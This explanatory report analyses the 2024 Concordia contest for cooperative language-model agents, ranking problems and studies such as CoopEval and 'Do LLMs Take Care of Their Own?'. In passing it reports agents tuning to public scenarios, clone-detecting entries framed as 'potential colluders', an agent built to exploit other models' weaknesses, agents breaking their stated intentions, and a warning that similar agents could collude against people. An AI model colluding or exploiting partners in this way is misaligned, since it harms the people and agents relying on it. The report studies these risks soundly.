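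A scenario like this would violate the organisers' condition that an agent does well only by taking opportunities for mutual gain. Smith and colleagues say only that defection "typically" reduced an agent's own performance, and they acknowledge that the test scenarios contained opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Haggling has a subtler version of this problem because, if any agreed price counts as cooperation, the ideal score is the same for a fair price and a very one-sided one, while the harder bargainer earns a higher individual return.

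Trivedi and colleagues had also proposed measuring the background players' returns. According to Smith and colleagues, the Game Master also scored the focal agents' partners, so the organisers should have had the data, but their report doesn't include the background players' returns. A language model also read the game logs and rated the agents' fairness, empathy and aggressiveness. The report includes these ratings, but they did not affect the ranking.

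## How well did the 2024 agents cooperate, and did the old problems return?

In the 2024 contest, 197 people made 878 submission attempts between September and November, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Smith and colleagues found that the average agent scored 0.426 out of 1. The average was fairly low in most of the 14 test scenarios, but close to 0.9 in one.

The score measures what each agent earned, so the result does not mean that the agents cooperated 43% of the time. Two merchants in Haggling who agreed on a fair price would presumably both score well below 1, even though they had cooperated perfectly.

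### Skills that cost points

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it required. Smith and colleagues used these labels to estimate how much each skill requirement lowered the average agent's score. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the score by between 10 and 20 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the test works, since agents did worse in scenarios that required more cooperative skill.

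The estimates for individual skills are less certain because there were only five substrates. Only Reality Show had the convention-following label, so agents may have been bad at following conventions or had some other difficulty with that story. Every substrate except Haggling had the persuasion label, so the persuasion estimate largely compares Haggling with the other four.

In the game logs, agents got distracted from their task, made selfish decisions or lost track of their goals. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the language model. Contestants also reported that agents frequently said one thing and then did another. A partner can't easily tell this inconsistency from a broken promise, so it could damage trust even when the agent didn't intend to deceive.

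### How many entries beat the baseline?

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 of the 25 submissions had done better than its best baseline agent, but Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better. The figures are compatible because the 15 include every entry with a higher Elo rating than *rational_agent*, a preset agent that the organisers included for comparison, however small the lead. The smallest lead was 3 points, 1480 to 1477, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.4%. If all 25 entries had been as good as the baseline, about half would have rated above it by chance.

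For the smaller figure, Smith and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for some scenarios being harder than others, and counted only the entries that beat the baseline by too much to attribute to chance. Most of the rest were about as good as the baseline or significantly worse. Even the highest-rated entry, with 1588 points, had an expected win rate of only 65% against the baseline.

### The three winning designs

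Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won the contest with an agent called *taehun_cgcal*. It looks for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit. In Haggling, it might look for a price that both merchants would accept and check that the price still leaves it a profit.

Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel, an independent entrant, took second place with *fluffyagent_v16*. This agent first infers a structured picture of the world and the other agents from limited observations. It then reasons about this picture using a "trusted-advisor" prompt, which draws on game theory and the idea that people reason imperfectly. A final component combines the picture and the reasoning to choose an action.

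Hyeonggeun Yun's third-place agent is based on *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. It gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

The basic idea probably did not decide an entry's success. Another agent with loss aversion in its name came 18th, a point below the baseline. In a survey that 20 teams answered, those that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that had not. Teams that rated their programming skill higher tended to rank better (a correlation of 0.81), while those with more experience with language models tended to rank somewhat worse (0.48). The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that careful engineering mattered a lot.

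### How cross-play changed the ranking

In the first round, entries played with copies of themselves and with background players that the organisers had designed. The top five entries and the baseline then played each other.

| Agent | First-round Elo (place) | Cross-play Elo (place) | Cross-play place by voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1st |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 2nd |
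| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 3rd |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 5th |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 6th |
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 4th |

The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, came last in cross-play, below the baseline, while taehun_cgcal rose from fourth to first. The organisers recalculated the Elo ratings using only the six finalists, so ratings from the two rounds are not directly comparable. But the baseline took part in both rounds, so each agent can be compared with it. Megamind's expected win rate against the baseline fell from 65% to 46%, and super_agent also lost most of its advantage. The rate for taehun_cgcal barely changed, from 62% to 64%.

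Megamind ranked higher under the voting methods than by Elo. Under Copeland's method, it beat super_agent and the baseline head-to-head and lost to the other three. Narrow wins and heavy losses could explain why it still came last by Elo. When Smith and colleagues combined both rounds, its Elo rating was also above the baseline's. So it is unclear whether megamind was worse than the baseline in cross-play, but it ranked below the three winners under every method.

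Three voting methods also ranked it first or joint first in the first round, so its lead there did not depend on Elo alone. A fourth, experimental method ranked it second. The same four methods ranked the eventual winner anywhere from second to 13th.

Smith and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Megamind's team had given it several "expert" personalities, from which it chose the one best suited to counter its opponents. This may have worked better against background players with simple habits than against agents that were also adapting. Chance may also have played a part, since only six agents took part and Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings. Still, an agent that did well against the organisers' background players did not necessarily do well against other contestants' agents.

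### Which problems came back?

Several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suspect *overfitting*, or tuning an agent to details that do not carry over to new cases. The 2024 test seems to have exposed such tuning better than the 2023 one did. But this makes the average score harder to interpret, because a low score may reflect a contestant's tuning more than the limits of language models.

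Contestants had good reason to tune their agents, because they could submit one every 24 hours and see its score on a public leaderboard. According to the survey, teams watched which agents were leading and tried to guess their methods from their names, and a few disguised their own agents' names.

Some teams again tried to have their agents recognise copies of themselves, as the 2023 winners had done with a greeting. *Secret AIgent* was designed to detect clones so that identical agents could cooperate. *Sherlock* looked for other Sherlocks, which its description calls "potential colluders", and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. The two entries came 20th and 23rd, both below the baseline. Detecting copies may still have helped them, since other parts of the agents could explain the low ranks.

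The team behind *peace_agent* described the contest as "a zero-sum competitive environment". The organisers had designed the games to offer mutual gains, so the team was wrong about them, but the ranking was zero-sum because one entry could rise only if another fell. The team's agent repeated other agents' stated actions back to them in altered form, to exploit the weaknesses of language models. No agent of that name appears in the published rankings, so it is unclear how well this worked.

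### Why rankings can reward spite

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, examined this conflict in July 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose players in a tournament sometimes get the chance to secretly make an opponent lose 100 points, without gaining or losing any themselves. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank might even give up a few points to do it, because the opponent may then drop below them. The incentive is strongest when there are few entrants. With only two, every game becomes pure conflict, whereas in a large field a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival.

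Oesterheld's solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Agents from group A play only against agents from group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. An agent's rank then doesn't depend on the score of any agent it has played. However, the organisers learn less about each agent, because with 40 entrants, each would meet about half as many opponents as in a full tournament. Outsiders could also bring the problem back by merging the two rankings and declaring an overall winner.

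In the Concordia Contest's cross-play round, the finalists' rivals were also their partners. The post warns about this structure, though it does not discuss the contest. The first round and the 2023 contest did not have this structure, because entries never played with their rivals. When agents in 2023 removed a background player, they did it to take its territory. This was exploitation, and splitting the entrants into groups would not have prevented it.

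Nothing suggests that spite decided the 2024 final, and the winning agent was designed to find common ground. Oesterheld's solution would also have had drawbacks there, because dividing the finalists into two groups of three would have left each with only three opponents and produced two winners.

### Would a stronger model have cooperated more?

All the 2024 agents ran on one small model, Gemma 2, which sometimes failed to produce relevant text. A stronger model would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it would not necessarily cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four *social dilemmas*, games in which each player is tempted to defect although everyone does better if all cooperate. Most were much newer than Gemma 2, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average score was 0.072, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects)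 to 1 (everyone cooperates). The newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The newer models were told to maximise their own points and played each game once. Under those conditions, defection is the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, so they were not playing badly. The score of 0.072 is not comparable with the contest's 0.426, which is on a different scale and comes from longer interactions in which agents could talk.

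Tewolde and colleagues then kept the models and their goals the same and changed the rules of the interaction.

| Rule added | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember what happened | 0.587 |
| Reputation | New partners can see a player's past actions | 0.321, or 0.227 with a fuller history |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party with a published plan decide for them | 0.695 |
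| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract works. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for a selfish player, whatever the other player does. In the experiment, each model proposed a contract, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to accept the winner.

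A high average can still hide unequal results, as it did in 2023. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this rule.

They also proved that each type of rule can, in theory, sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences in the table come from how well the models used them. In a later article, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), Tewolde cautions that the study tested particular versions of each rule. Reputation, for example, might work better if agents could agree on how to judge one another's past actions.

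CoopEval's results suggest that changing the rules can increase cooperation more than using a newer model. They provide little evidence about scaffolds, which contestants designed around a fixed model, because CoopEval did not use specially built agents. Tewolde and colleagues leave scaffolded agents to future research.

### Cooperating with similar agents

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studied a more general form of what the clone-detecting entries attempted. (Kundu and Tewolde are both listed as 2024 contestants.) The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

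Suppose both players plan to defect, and one thinks that if it switches to cooperating, the other will too with probability b. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is more than one half. This reasoning is controversial. Critics object that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still earns more whatever the other player does.

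Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

Some models cooperated even when the score was meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that they could learn nothing about the other player from such a score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude treated it much like any other score.

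Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. Their answers on a test of expert knowledge differed a lot, so they nearly always defected when given a score based on actual agreement. But when they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and cooperated far more often.

An agent that cooperates because of a similarity score is easy to exploit if someone can fake the score. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents might collude against other people. Even a reliable score would help only with partners that resemble the agent, but the contests were also meant to test cooperation with partners that do not.

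### Later contests

No third contest seems to have followed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog has no post about one up to 9 September 2026. Google DeepMind did release version 2.0 of the Concordia library in August 2025, according to the blog.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a related contest, run by another group at NeurIPS 2025, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. One of its four games was a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could talk before each decision. The organisers had one division for small models and another for models of any size, so their results do not depend on a single model. But they also had trouble with rankings. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, agents could do well because their opponents made invalid moves.

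The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* announced another contest for August 2026, covering bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Its agents could face human players as well as other agents, unlike those in the Melting Pot and Concordia contests.
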